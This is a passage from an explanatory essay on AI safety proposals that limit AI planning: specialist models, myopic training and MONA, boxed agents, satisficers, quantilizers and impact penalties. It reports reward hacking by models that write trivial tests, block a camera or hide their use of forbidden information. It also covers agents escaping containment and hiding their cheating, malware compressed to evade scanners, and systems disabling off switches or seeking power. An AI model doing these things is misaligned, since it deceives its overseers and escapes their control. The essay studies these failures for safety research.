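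If real skills build on each other like this, a developer might have to train a scheduler on many things besides scheduling and remove those other skills later. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and they point out that a self-driving car doesn't first need to be trained on a library of text. AlphaZero didn't need broad training either. The result from Michaud and colleagues shows that learning a narrow skill sometimes requires broader training, but in their case that training consisted only of easier puzzles of the same kind.

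### Who wants to build specialists?

Microsoft is the largest company to have proposed specialisation as a safety measure. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, announced a new research team that would build very capable systems for particular problems, with limits on their autonomy. He argued that a series of superintelligences for separate domains would be easier to contain and align than one that could do everything. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company was willing to give up some capability to keep humans in control. Suleyman said nobody had given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe, and he acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster.

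However, the essay gives no method for keeping a medical system's planning within medicine. Its main example is MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors managed about 20%. MAI-DxO got its best results by directing o3, a general language model from OpenAI, so it specialised in medicine without being confined to it. The first product on Suleyman's list is a personal AI companion that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which would require very broad knowledge of people.

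In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that automating many tasks doesn't require a single system that can do them all. He thought specialised systems might be easier to control, but saw strong incentives to build general ones. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre called for powerful AI tools that could have one or two of high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but not all three. This seems more practical than demanding narrowness alone, since a general system with little autonomy could still answer questions on any subject. But it would mean relying on people to keep that system's autonomy low, because it could plan across domains.

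### What does narrowness cost?

These proposals are much more likely to succeed if specialists can compete with general systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two unusually directly. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained its o1 model further on programming and added hand-designed strategies for generating and selecting answers. OpenAI later tested o3, which used no strategies designed for the contest.

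| | Rating on Codeforces, a programming site | Olympiad points, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1 specialised for the contest | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

Specialisation helped a great deal, but o3, the next general model, did better without it. The comparison shows that the hand-designed strategies soon became unnecessary. Practice in the domain may still have mattered, because o3 had also had more reinforcement learning, including on programming.

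Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some problems. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Theorem proving was Ngo's main example of a skill that might stay narrow. A narrow prover may still be possible, but a company whose general model already proves theorems has little commercial reason to build one.

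In protein design, general and specialised systems have worked together. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, showed evidence of binding across five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test. This closely resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that a general model did much of the planning.

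Specialised systems are still ahead in some areas. Stockfish plays chess far better than any language model has without tools, and weather services use AI models trained on weather records, not on text. Rathi and Radford built a program to recognise medical words from two small models with 122 million parameters in total. Its accuracy score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model more than three times its size. Specialised systems like these use little computing power and run fast, which matters when they have to process billions of words or positions.

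Most of these specialists predict or classify things rather than plan. A weather model, for example, doesn't choose between actions. Specialists that do plan work best when someone can state the whole problem precisely, as in chess or vehicle routing. Narrowness therefore seems to be a small disadvantage in work like that and a large one in work that keeps raising unexpected problems, such as running a company. Unfortunately, people most want capable agents for the second kind of work.

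### Supplying the missing knowledge

Even a specialist that competes well is confined only while it lacks the knowledge to plan in other domains. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of supplying missing knowledge, using 1,000 questions about the biology they had filtered out, each with a short passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they were given the passage. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of the dangerous subject, made models fail even with the passage. But no combination of safeguards worked against someone who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

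An agent with a search engine could find such passages, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tools like this limit what changes to training can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could take advantage of this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its model and storing it in a database that only trusted users' sessions could consult. That might work well for the genetics of a virus, but it would do little to keep a delivery agent ignorant of people, since the agent reads their emails.

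Finding an answer in a passage is also much easier than planning with what the passage says. A better test would give a medical textbook to a model trained without medicine and ask it to plan several weeks of treatment for a patient. If it did nearly as well as an unfiltered model with the same textbook, filtering would have removed the facts but left the ability to plan with them. If it did much worse, even though it could answer questions about the textbook, planning in medicine would require more than having the facts.

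Michaud and colleagues raise the same issue at the end of their study. If a language model's apparent generality comes from many task-specific circuits, developers could in principle move the ones they want into a competent specialist model. If it comes from a single algorithm, it may be hard to make any narrow system as strong as a general one.

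## Can training limit how far ahead a system plans?

Developers may find it hard to keep an agent ignorant of people, but they could still try to stop training from rewarding plans whose benefits come late. Suppose the delivery scheduler spends part of today winning the manager's trust so that the manager will let it edit the delivery records next month. This slightly reduces its reward now but greatly increases it later. If training gave no credit for the later reward, there would be no basis for reinforcing the first step.

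This is different from limiting practice to short tasks. A developer could let the scheduler practise on jobs that last for months and still choose which later rewards count towards each action.

### Discounts and cut-offs

The discount factor γ is the simplest way to make that choice. A reward of 10 that arrives ten steps later is worth 10 × γ¹⁰ now, which is about 9.04 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.01 when γ is 0.5. If winning the manager's trust means giving up 1 point now to gain 10 points ten steps later, it is worthwhile when γ is 0.99 but not when γ is 0.5.

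However, a discount only shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 2,000 ten steps later is still worth about 1.95 today, which would justify the same cost. A cut-off is stricter, because rewards after a certain step don't count at all.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but chooses each action by planning in a model where rewards stop after N steps. Holtman sees three advantages. The agent never works to gain new abilities that would take more than N steps to become worthwhile, so people can interpret its actions more easily. Mistakes in how its reward function values the distant future do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

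A cut-off works only if it covers everything the agent uses to compare plans, including any learned values that already count later rewards. Holtman's agent adds up only the rewards within its N steps. But N also has to be large enough for the job, and an agent that plans deliveries a week ahead could still do harm within that week.

### A planner in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a cut-off with a physical barrier. Their "boxed myopic" agent runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining steps earn no reward.

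The agent chooses actions only for the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has already received all of that reward. Power outside the room is therefore useless to the agent, even if it knows exactly how to gain that power. Unlike a planner trained only on science, this agent doesn't have to be ignorant of people for the limit to work.

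Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than what the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent with the first belief could trick the operator into starting something that would later alter the memory.

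The proposed solution is to make the agent favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a constant β less than 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight to about a thousandth of its original value. Modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, so the agent should come to prefer models in which nothing outside the room affects the current episode's reward.

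If that assumption about memory is right, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes while it learns. As evidence for the memory assumption, they note that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is rather loose support for a claim about rooms and worlds.

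The proof applies only once the agent has learned enough. A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the period before that and accepts that the design isn't practical. The agent would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. It would also still have a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. An operator who left the room and acted on a bad plan could do a lot of damage, even though the agent would gain nothing.

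### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

A scheduler that ignores all later rewards won't reserve a van for tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way around this called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They aimed to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Their main concern was hacks that take several steps, like winning the manager's trust to falsify the records.

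Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the best total of immediate and later rewards. MONA instead favours the action a, in situation s, that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, but must not base the estimate on what the action actually leads to. Reserving a van earns nothing today, but the manager can see why it will help and approve it. Befriending the manager earns nothing extra unless the manager thinks it is a good use of the scheduler's time.

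Theorem 3.1 describes the difference in terms of incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the total the agent is maximising. When an ordinary agent takes action aᵢ, it has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end of the task. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state at step i, the immediate reward and the approval. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because later rewards aren't part of what it maximises.

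MONA removes the reward for setting up a deception that would benefit the system later. But the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer now, because doing so is a way to control the overseer's approval.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the test-writing study, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers rewarded the model for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. They trained some copies of the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, using the same rewards for both.

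After about 500 training steps, the ordinary copies were cheating. Given the task of writing a program to sort a list, one copy wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA copy wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary copies earned more reward, but the MONA copies' programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

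It isn't obvious why MONA worked here, since an easy test can be just as correct as a hard one. Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who worked on the study, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the model grading the tests also gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. So MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but something else had to encourage good ones.

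The gridworld study used a much simpler setting, a 4 by 4 board where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, which was meant to limit the agent to one box. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasted at most 50 steps, so successful cheating always earned at least 1.5 points, while an agent that didn't cheat could never earn more than 1.

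*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from DeepMind's released data and the best result from a small follow-up experiment.

| Training | Pushed in one box, as intended | Blocked the camera and cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

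The contrast between the first two rows is striking, but the ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, and few overseers know that much. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed to look more than one step ahead to do well, but it cheated again when it looked too far ahead. Even with large errors, they found an intermediate horizon that worked.

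Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple programs that had learned to predict good behaviour and cheating. The resulting agent never cheated, but it also failed at most of its attempts, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the result doesn't show whether an agent trained for longer would cheat. The figures in the first two rows are DeepMind's own data, so they aren't an independent replication.

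A third study, in which the model reviewed loan applications, had a similar result. Ordinary training taught the model to use information it was supposed to ignore and to hide that it was doing so, while MONA did not.

### The overseer's foresight

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the test-writing study, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs discouraged this, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to spot than a scheme spread over many steps. How easy they are to spot depends on the size of the step, since a step as large as a whole business plan can contain a scheme of its own.

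Training with MONA also rules out good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. In the warehouse, the scheduler would never learn a clever route whose advantages the manager couldn't see beforehand.

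Letting the overseer see how things turn out would be an obvious remedy, but it can undo the benefit. In one version of the loan study, another copy of the model finished each task, approval depended on the result, and the cheating came back. If approval came from playing out the whole task in the real world, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the overseer's estimates are perfect, a MONA agent acts optimally over the whole task, just as a one-step search does with accurate values. MONA therefore limits an agent's plans to what the overseer can foresee, rather than making them short. An overseer who plans decades ahead could train an agent to carry out plans of that length.

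Ngo had criticised this kind of training in 2020, with an example that Filan retells. An AI is writing a book, and a person approves or rejects each paragraph by imagining where the book is going. If the person imagines a bestseller and doesn't realise it will be propaganda, their approval rewards a harmful long-range plan, even if the AI has never earned any reward from later chapters. This seems right, though the AI would have to make every paragraph look good to someone who didn't know the plan, which is harder than making only the finished book look good.

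In 2025, the DeepMind researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. But they expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems improved. For example, an agent trained to make money might start sending malicious software, and a scanner would catch it. If developers then used the scanner's results in ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the software so that the scanner missed it. MONA would not reinforce the compression, because an overseer would see no reason to approve of it. The advice to wait may already be out of date, because OpenAI's agents escaped containment in 2026 and tried to hide their cheating.

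### Can short-sighted training produce a far-sighted system?

"Myopic" can describe either a training method or the system it produces, and the two can differ. Pretraining scores a language model on one word at a time, yet the model learns to write long, coherent essays.

In a blog post about the method, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that a system can pick up foresight by imitation. People planned much of the text it learned from, so a model that continues such text well will often continue the plan too. A model can write a schedule for a six-month project because people have written many such schedules, even if none of its training rewards depended on what happened six months later.

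Pretraining seems to be short-sighted in one important way. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman point out that GPT-3 could have made its own text very easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would be unlikely, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be almost certain. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded it for predicting text that people had written, not for steering text towards something predictable.

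Even next-word training could teach a model to do work early that helps only later. The model's later predictions use calculations it made at earlier words, so when it makes an error on a later word, training also adjusts those earlier calculations. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine tested this by training models in a way that prevented errors on later words from changing how they handled earlier ones.

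"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" found clear evidence on an artificial task that ordinary training teaches a model to prepare for later words. On ordinary text, the evidence mostly suggested that calculations useful for the next word also happen to be useful for later ones. But deliberate preparation increased with model size, which is consistent with the rhyming experiments, where silent planning also generally improved with size.

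A system that aims only at immediate outcomes may not need an accurate world model, but pretraining has already taught language models a good deal about the world. Developers who apply MONA to a language model therefore start with a system that may already be able to plan far ahead. This short-sighted training can avoid rewarding hidden long-range plans, but the system may still be able to make them.

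Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe an agent that thinks about its own goals during a task and picks an action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA doesn't reward the agent for doing this, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't.

More encouragingly, when the researchers started with a gridworld agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop. MONA can therefore remove a habit as well as avoid creating one. But that agent's cheating lost it approval, because the ideal overseer favoured steps that led to the intended result. A plan whose every step looked sensible to the overseer would lose no approval, so MONA might leave it in place.

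### Would short-horizon systems be useful enough?

A reliable limit on planning would be little help if long-range planners were so much more capable that nobody wanted a limited system. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that such a large advantage was unlikely. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with software or a bridge design. A strategy to maximise a company's value over a decade is long-term, because nobody can confidently assess it until the company has tried it.

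In their view, an AI that plans for years would be competing with people who have excellent short-term AI to do their engineering, research and security, rather than with unaided people. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

Their main reason is that the world becomes harder to predict as the horizon gets longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting the next few days, but not at forecasting a date six months away. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of large companies, who earned three times as much, and 0.6 for mayors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, companies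 would choose leaders with higher scores.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI because they compare people with fairly similar abilities, none of whom could read every email in a company each morning, as an AI might. The point about prediction is stronger, but a long-range planner doesn't always need detailed forecasts. Money, allies and computing power are useful in almost any future, so an agent could spend years collecting them without knowing what it would use them for.

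Barak and Edelman also thought long-range planners would be hard to train. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts will get through 100 steps and earn a reward. Developers have since made progress, partly by giving partial credit when an agent meets some of a task's requirements, as Surge AI did with its office tasks. Agents that can finish a week of human work were far beyond what existed in 2022. But a week is much shorter than the years Barak and Edelman had in mind, and much of that work would count as short-term by their definition.

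One of their examples, which closely anticipated the MONA study, was an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. They asked whether it would write a faulty test now to make later tasks easier, and predicted that it wouldn't if training rewarded each task separately. DeepMind's results support this prediction, since copies trained on both steps together wrote easy tests to help themselves later, while copies trained on one step at a time didn't. However, developers now train many agents on the results of long sequences of steps.

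One reader of the essay argued that an AI needs to find only a single long-range strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. That demands too much, because they claim only that their argument is more likely right than wrong. Another reader doubted that science and engineering are short-term at all. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof. A good software engineer designs a program for needs that will arise years later, while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter.

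The second objection is more serious because it concerns the work that short-term AI is supposed to do. A system that judged each paper or program only on its own merits might miss the research that matters most. People could supply the long-range direction, as the overseer does in MONA, but they would have to understand the research well enough to direct it. That would be hard if the system understood it far better than they did.

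### A legal limit on long-term planners

Some researchers want the law to restrict long-range planners directly. Michael Cohen, who helped design the boxed agent, proposed this in 2024 with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. Their *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, concerns "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer plans they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

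Cohen and his co-authors argue that testing can't establish that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe. The agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and testing a dangerous agent in realistic conditions could be dangerous. They therefore want governments to prohibit developers from building the most capable long-term planners, and to control the resources needed to make them.

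A rule about horizons would be easier to check than a rule about generality. A regulator could check a company's training code for the length of episodes and the discount on later rewards. Both are definite numbers, whereas there is no agreed measure of how general a system is.

However, the definition depends on what developers designed an algorithm to do. A company could combine next-word training with reinforcement learning on short tasks and end up with an agent that plans months ahead, without designing it to. METR's time horizons would not show whether such an agent is a long-term planner, because they measure task difficulty.

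The Sanders and Casar bill partly avoids this problem, because its definition based on the ability to disempower humanity applies however a system was trained. But a regulator can't tell from a company's training code whether a system has that ability, and would have to find a safe way to test for it.

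## Does giving a system a bounded task bound its planning?

A limit on horizon restricts which later rewards count. Developers could instead leave the horizon alone and give the system a smaller task. If an AI system's whole task is to paint one car pink, it gains nothing by planning to paint a second. The hope is that a system that has to produce only one thing, and only well enough, would have no reason to plan on a large scale even if it could.

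Yudkowsky developed this idea under the name "task-directed AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the aim as a system that could paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

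A task-directed AGI would carry out a series of such orders from people. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might be easier to make safe than a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own, because it could ask its users questions as it worked and would need only enough power for the job. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing patients should also be easier than explaining everything people value. Even so, the article suggests that building a task-directed AGI instead of a sovereign might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

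### When is the cauldron full?

Arbital's main example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick is a planner that scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The job has a place, a deadline and a maximum score, so it looks like a bounded task.

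But a planner that maximises its expected score still has no reason to stop, because its camera might be faulty and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. Another bucket makes success slightly more likely, and the score includes no penalty for fetching it. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and every precaution halves it, the first adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success and the tenth adds about 0.001, but the gain never reaches zero.

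The broomstick could later take precautions that don't involve water, such as installing more cameras, locking out anyone who might empty the cauldron, or disabling its own off switch. A small goal can therefore call for wide-ranging actions, which is the central objection to relying on bounded tasks.

Existing AI agents often stop when a job looks finished, so the broomstick example is partly a warning about stricter optimisers. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were only looking for answers to an assignment, and the size of the assignment did not limit what they did to complete it.

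### Settling for good enough

One response is to build a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan above some threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956. The broomstick could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Carrying a few buckets would qualify, and the broomstick could then stop. Arbital tentatively counts this as a real task, because ever more strenuous plans would not satisfy the rule any better.

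However, flooding the workshop also has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. If the search finds that plan first, the broomstick will carry it out, because a satisficer's goal neither rewards nor penalises extreme plans. The broomstick might also build a second machine that maximises the chance of a full cauldron, since that would be a very reliable way to reach the threshold.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives a mathematical reason to expect satisficers to seek power. Suppose a robot can either take a cherry or go to a place where it can choose an apple or a banana, and it picks at random among the fruits that are good enough. If only one fruit is good enough, the robot goes to the place with more choice under two of the three possible goals. If two fruits are good enough, it goes there half the time under two of the three possible goals and always under the third.

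A system that stays switched on and controls more resources can bring about more outcomes, so gaining power is like going to the place with more choice. Turner's result covers any rule that chooses plans only by their expected scores. If the larger set of outcomes contains several relabelled copies of the smaller one, then for most relabelled versions of any goal, such a rule is at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one.

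The result counts all these versions equally, whereas developers choose goals deliberately. It also concerns systems that choose between outcomes, not systems that act at random. In *Pac-Man*, pressing random buttons soon loses the game, but steering towards a randomly chosen final position usually requires surviving the first level. A real satisficer that considered simple plans first would probably just carry buckets. Its safety would then come mostly from the order in which it considered plans, and little from the threshold. Turner suggests building in such a bias, for instance by having a system imitate people.

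### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer that makes such a bias precise. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If 10,000 people explained how they would fill a cauldron and q were 0.01, it would pick one of the best 100 answers at random.

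This limits the harm from anything the score leaves out. Suppose a person would take action a with probability p(a), and the action has a hidden cost c(a) of zero or more. The average cost of ordinary behaviour is

C = Σ p(a) c(a).

The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. No action can then have a probability above p(a)/q, so

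expected cost ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = C/q.

If C is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.01. For example, if a disaster has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, ordinary people cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts and the quantilizer at most once in 100. It would reach that rate only if every disastrous action were among the best-scoring 1%. The designers don't have to know what the hidden costs are, which is a big advantage because goals tend to go wrong in ways that nobody listed.

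Quantilizing does answer the cauldron problem. If one person in a million would flood the workshop, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would flood it at most once in 10,000 attempts, however much flooding improved the odds of success. Quantilizing limits the chance of building a maximiser in the same way. Unfortunately, it also limits brilliant ideas, so if one researcher in a million would think of a certain cure, the quantilizer would propose it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

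MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires one unusual step on each of three days, and a person takes each step with a probability of 0.01, independently of the others. The person would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If the steps score well, a quantilizer that chooses separately each day could take all three with certainty. Over n decisions, the expected harm can be up to 1/qⁿ times what the person would cause, instead of 1/q times. This is a serious weakness for agents that take hundreds of steps. Choosing a complete plan at the start would restore the 1/q bound, but the plan would have to include a response to whatever might happen.

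Language models are a convenient source of ordinary actions. A developer could have a model suggest 100 plans independently and carry out the one with the best score. Any given plan is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single suggestion, so the expected harm is again at most 100 times that of carrying out a single suggestion. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a looser version of this idea, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. But a language model is trained on many accounts of fraud and many stories about villains, so its ordinary actions may be less safe than a person's.

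### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty makes large changes to the world expensive. In its simplest form, the system chooses the plan with the highest value of

U − λD

where U is the plan's expected score, D measures how different the world would be from one in which the system did nothing, and λ is the price of each unit of difference. Suppose carrying buckets has a U of 0.95 and a D of 1, while flooding the workshop has a U of 0.999 and a D of 50. With λ at 0.01, buckets score 0.94 and flooding scores 0.499. The extra certainty from flooding is no longer worth having.

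The penalty weight λ has to be about right, though. With λ at 0.0005, flooding scores highest again. With λ at 1, carrying buckets scores −0.05, so the broomstick does better by doing nothing. Useful work can also change the world enormously, as a cure for cancer would, so the designers would have to separate the effects they want from those they don't.

Measuring D is harder still. If a full cauldron lets Mickey go to bed early, his early night counts as a difference, and the broomstick could improve its score by keeping him awake. The penalty then rewards a system for undoing the benefits of its own work, a failure researchers call offsetting. The penalty can also recreate the original problem, because a system can always try to make its impact slightly smaller or more certain to be small. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky warns that a naive version ends with "the whole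 universe maximized to minimize 'impact'".

He still thought low impact was probably much easier to specify than human values as a whole. The system could try to avoid needless effects and report any large ones it expected, so that people could check them. It might avoid some harmless effects and ask some unnecessary questions, but it would not need a complete understanding of harm.

### How much usefulness would this cost?

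DeepMind's researchers doubted that satisficers and quantilizers would be worthwhile safety measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that limiting how strongly a system optimises when it runs would restrict all of its planning. The paper also noted in April 2025 that most methods for limiting optimisation were untested in frontier AI systems, with MONA the notable exception, so nobody had properly measured their drawbacks.

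Taylor suggested a "targeted-impact" quantilizer, which would keep its impact low only in a chosen domain and could have large effects elsewhere. This might preserve more of its usefulness, but the designers would have to know where the dangerous effects would occur, and much of the appeal of quantilizing is that they don't need to know this.

DeepMind's researchers were more favourable to bounding a task from outside, by giving a system a well-defined job and fixed resources. They argue that most of what people want from AI, such as new cures for diseases, requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. A self-driving car, for example, does all the driving, but a person chooses the destination and can tell it to stop. This kind of limit doesn't require the system to optimise less, but the resource limits must be hard to exceed.

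People also have to keep supplying the tasks. In the discussion of task-directed AGI, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that this would quickly become impractical. If people needed AI advice to choose each task, and the AI advisers needed instructions too, the demand for human attention could grow exponentially. Christiano preferred a system that usually predicted people's instructions and only occasionally asked for them. Yudkowsky thought that making a burrito with few side effects was plausibly much easier than predicting what people would want in general. Christiano's design would save more labour, but it would also let the system choose tasks and so do some of the long-range planning that bounded tasks were meant to leave to people.

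### A planner that never acts

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed bounding the task in a different way. His planner would take a description of a situation, which could be imaginary, and a goal, and return a plan without carrying it out. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that such a planner would work out how to defeat Voldemort in much the same way as it would work out how to end world hunger. Ngo thought this planner was different from an agent trying to achieve something in its own situation.

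Yudkowsky agreed that such a system made sense and would be somewhat safer. But he argued that if someone described the real world to it, it would produce the same plans as a dangerous agent. He called it "only one line of outer shell command away" from being one, because a very short program could pass its plans to something that carried them out. He thought the danger came from the structure of planning, whether or not the system cared about reality. He also doubted that training would reliably produce a planner that cared only about hypothetical problems, since natural selection had not produced people who explicitly try to maximise their number of descendants.

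This part of his argument has aged well, since fairly simple software was enough to turn language models into agents.

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, expected some readers to object that describing a plan differs from executing it. People can review a description and refuse to act on it. Review is a good safeguard when a plan is easier to check than to find, as with a delivery route, but it is much weaker when the reviewers can't understand the plan. Alexander points out that if an extremely hard problem had a safe and easy solution, people would probably have thought of it already. The planner's answer may well be something like a design for tiny machines, which few people could check.

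Ngo suggested training the planner to give only short, high-level descriptions, so that it would spend nearly all its effort on the problem and very little on manipulating its readers. A short description does leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A plan is valuable because it was hard to find, and he thought the danger came from the thinking needed to find it.

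### Planning how to plan

Steven Byrnes distinguished two ways a request for a plan could go wrong. The system might return a plan that looks right but contains a trap, which careful reviewers might notice. Or it might do something harmful while still working on the plan, before there was anything to review.

The second danger arises because a system has to plan how to find a hard plan. In the chemistry problem, for example, it could read about boron or take over more computers to study it. Byrnes calls steps like reading internal, because they change only what the system knows or thinks about, and steps like taking over computers external.

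A bounded request therefore doesn't determine how the system will answer it. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that a system with limited jobs may need only limited powers, and that designers should prevent a dangerous search from running instead of trying to ensure it returns a safe answer. But he warns that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to remove the incentive to gain it in many places.

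In practice, bounding the planner means giving it a fixed library, a set amount of computing time and no connection to other machines. It could then read about boron only if someone had included the article, and could take over other computers only by first escaping its isolation. For a task with known requirements, such as laying out a chip, these limits might hinder the work very little. Research is harder to supply in advance because new results often raise unexpected questions. Someone would have to keep deciding what to add to the library, and the planner could influence that person through its requests.
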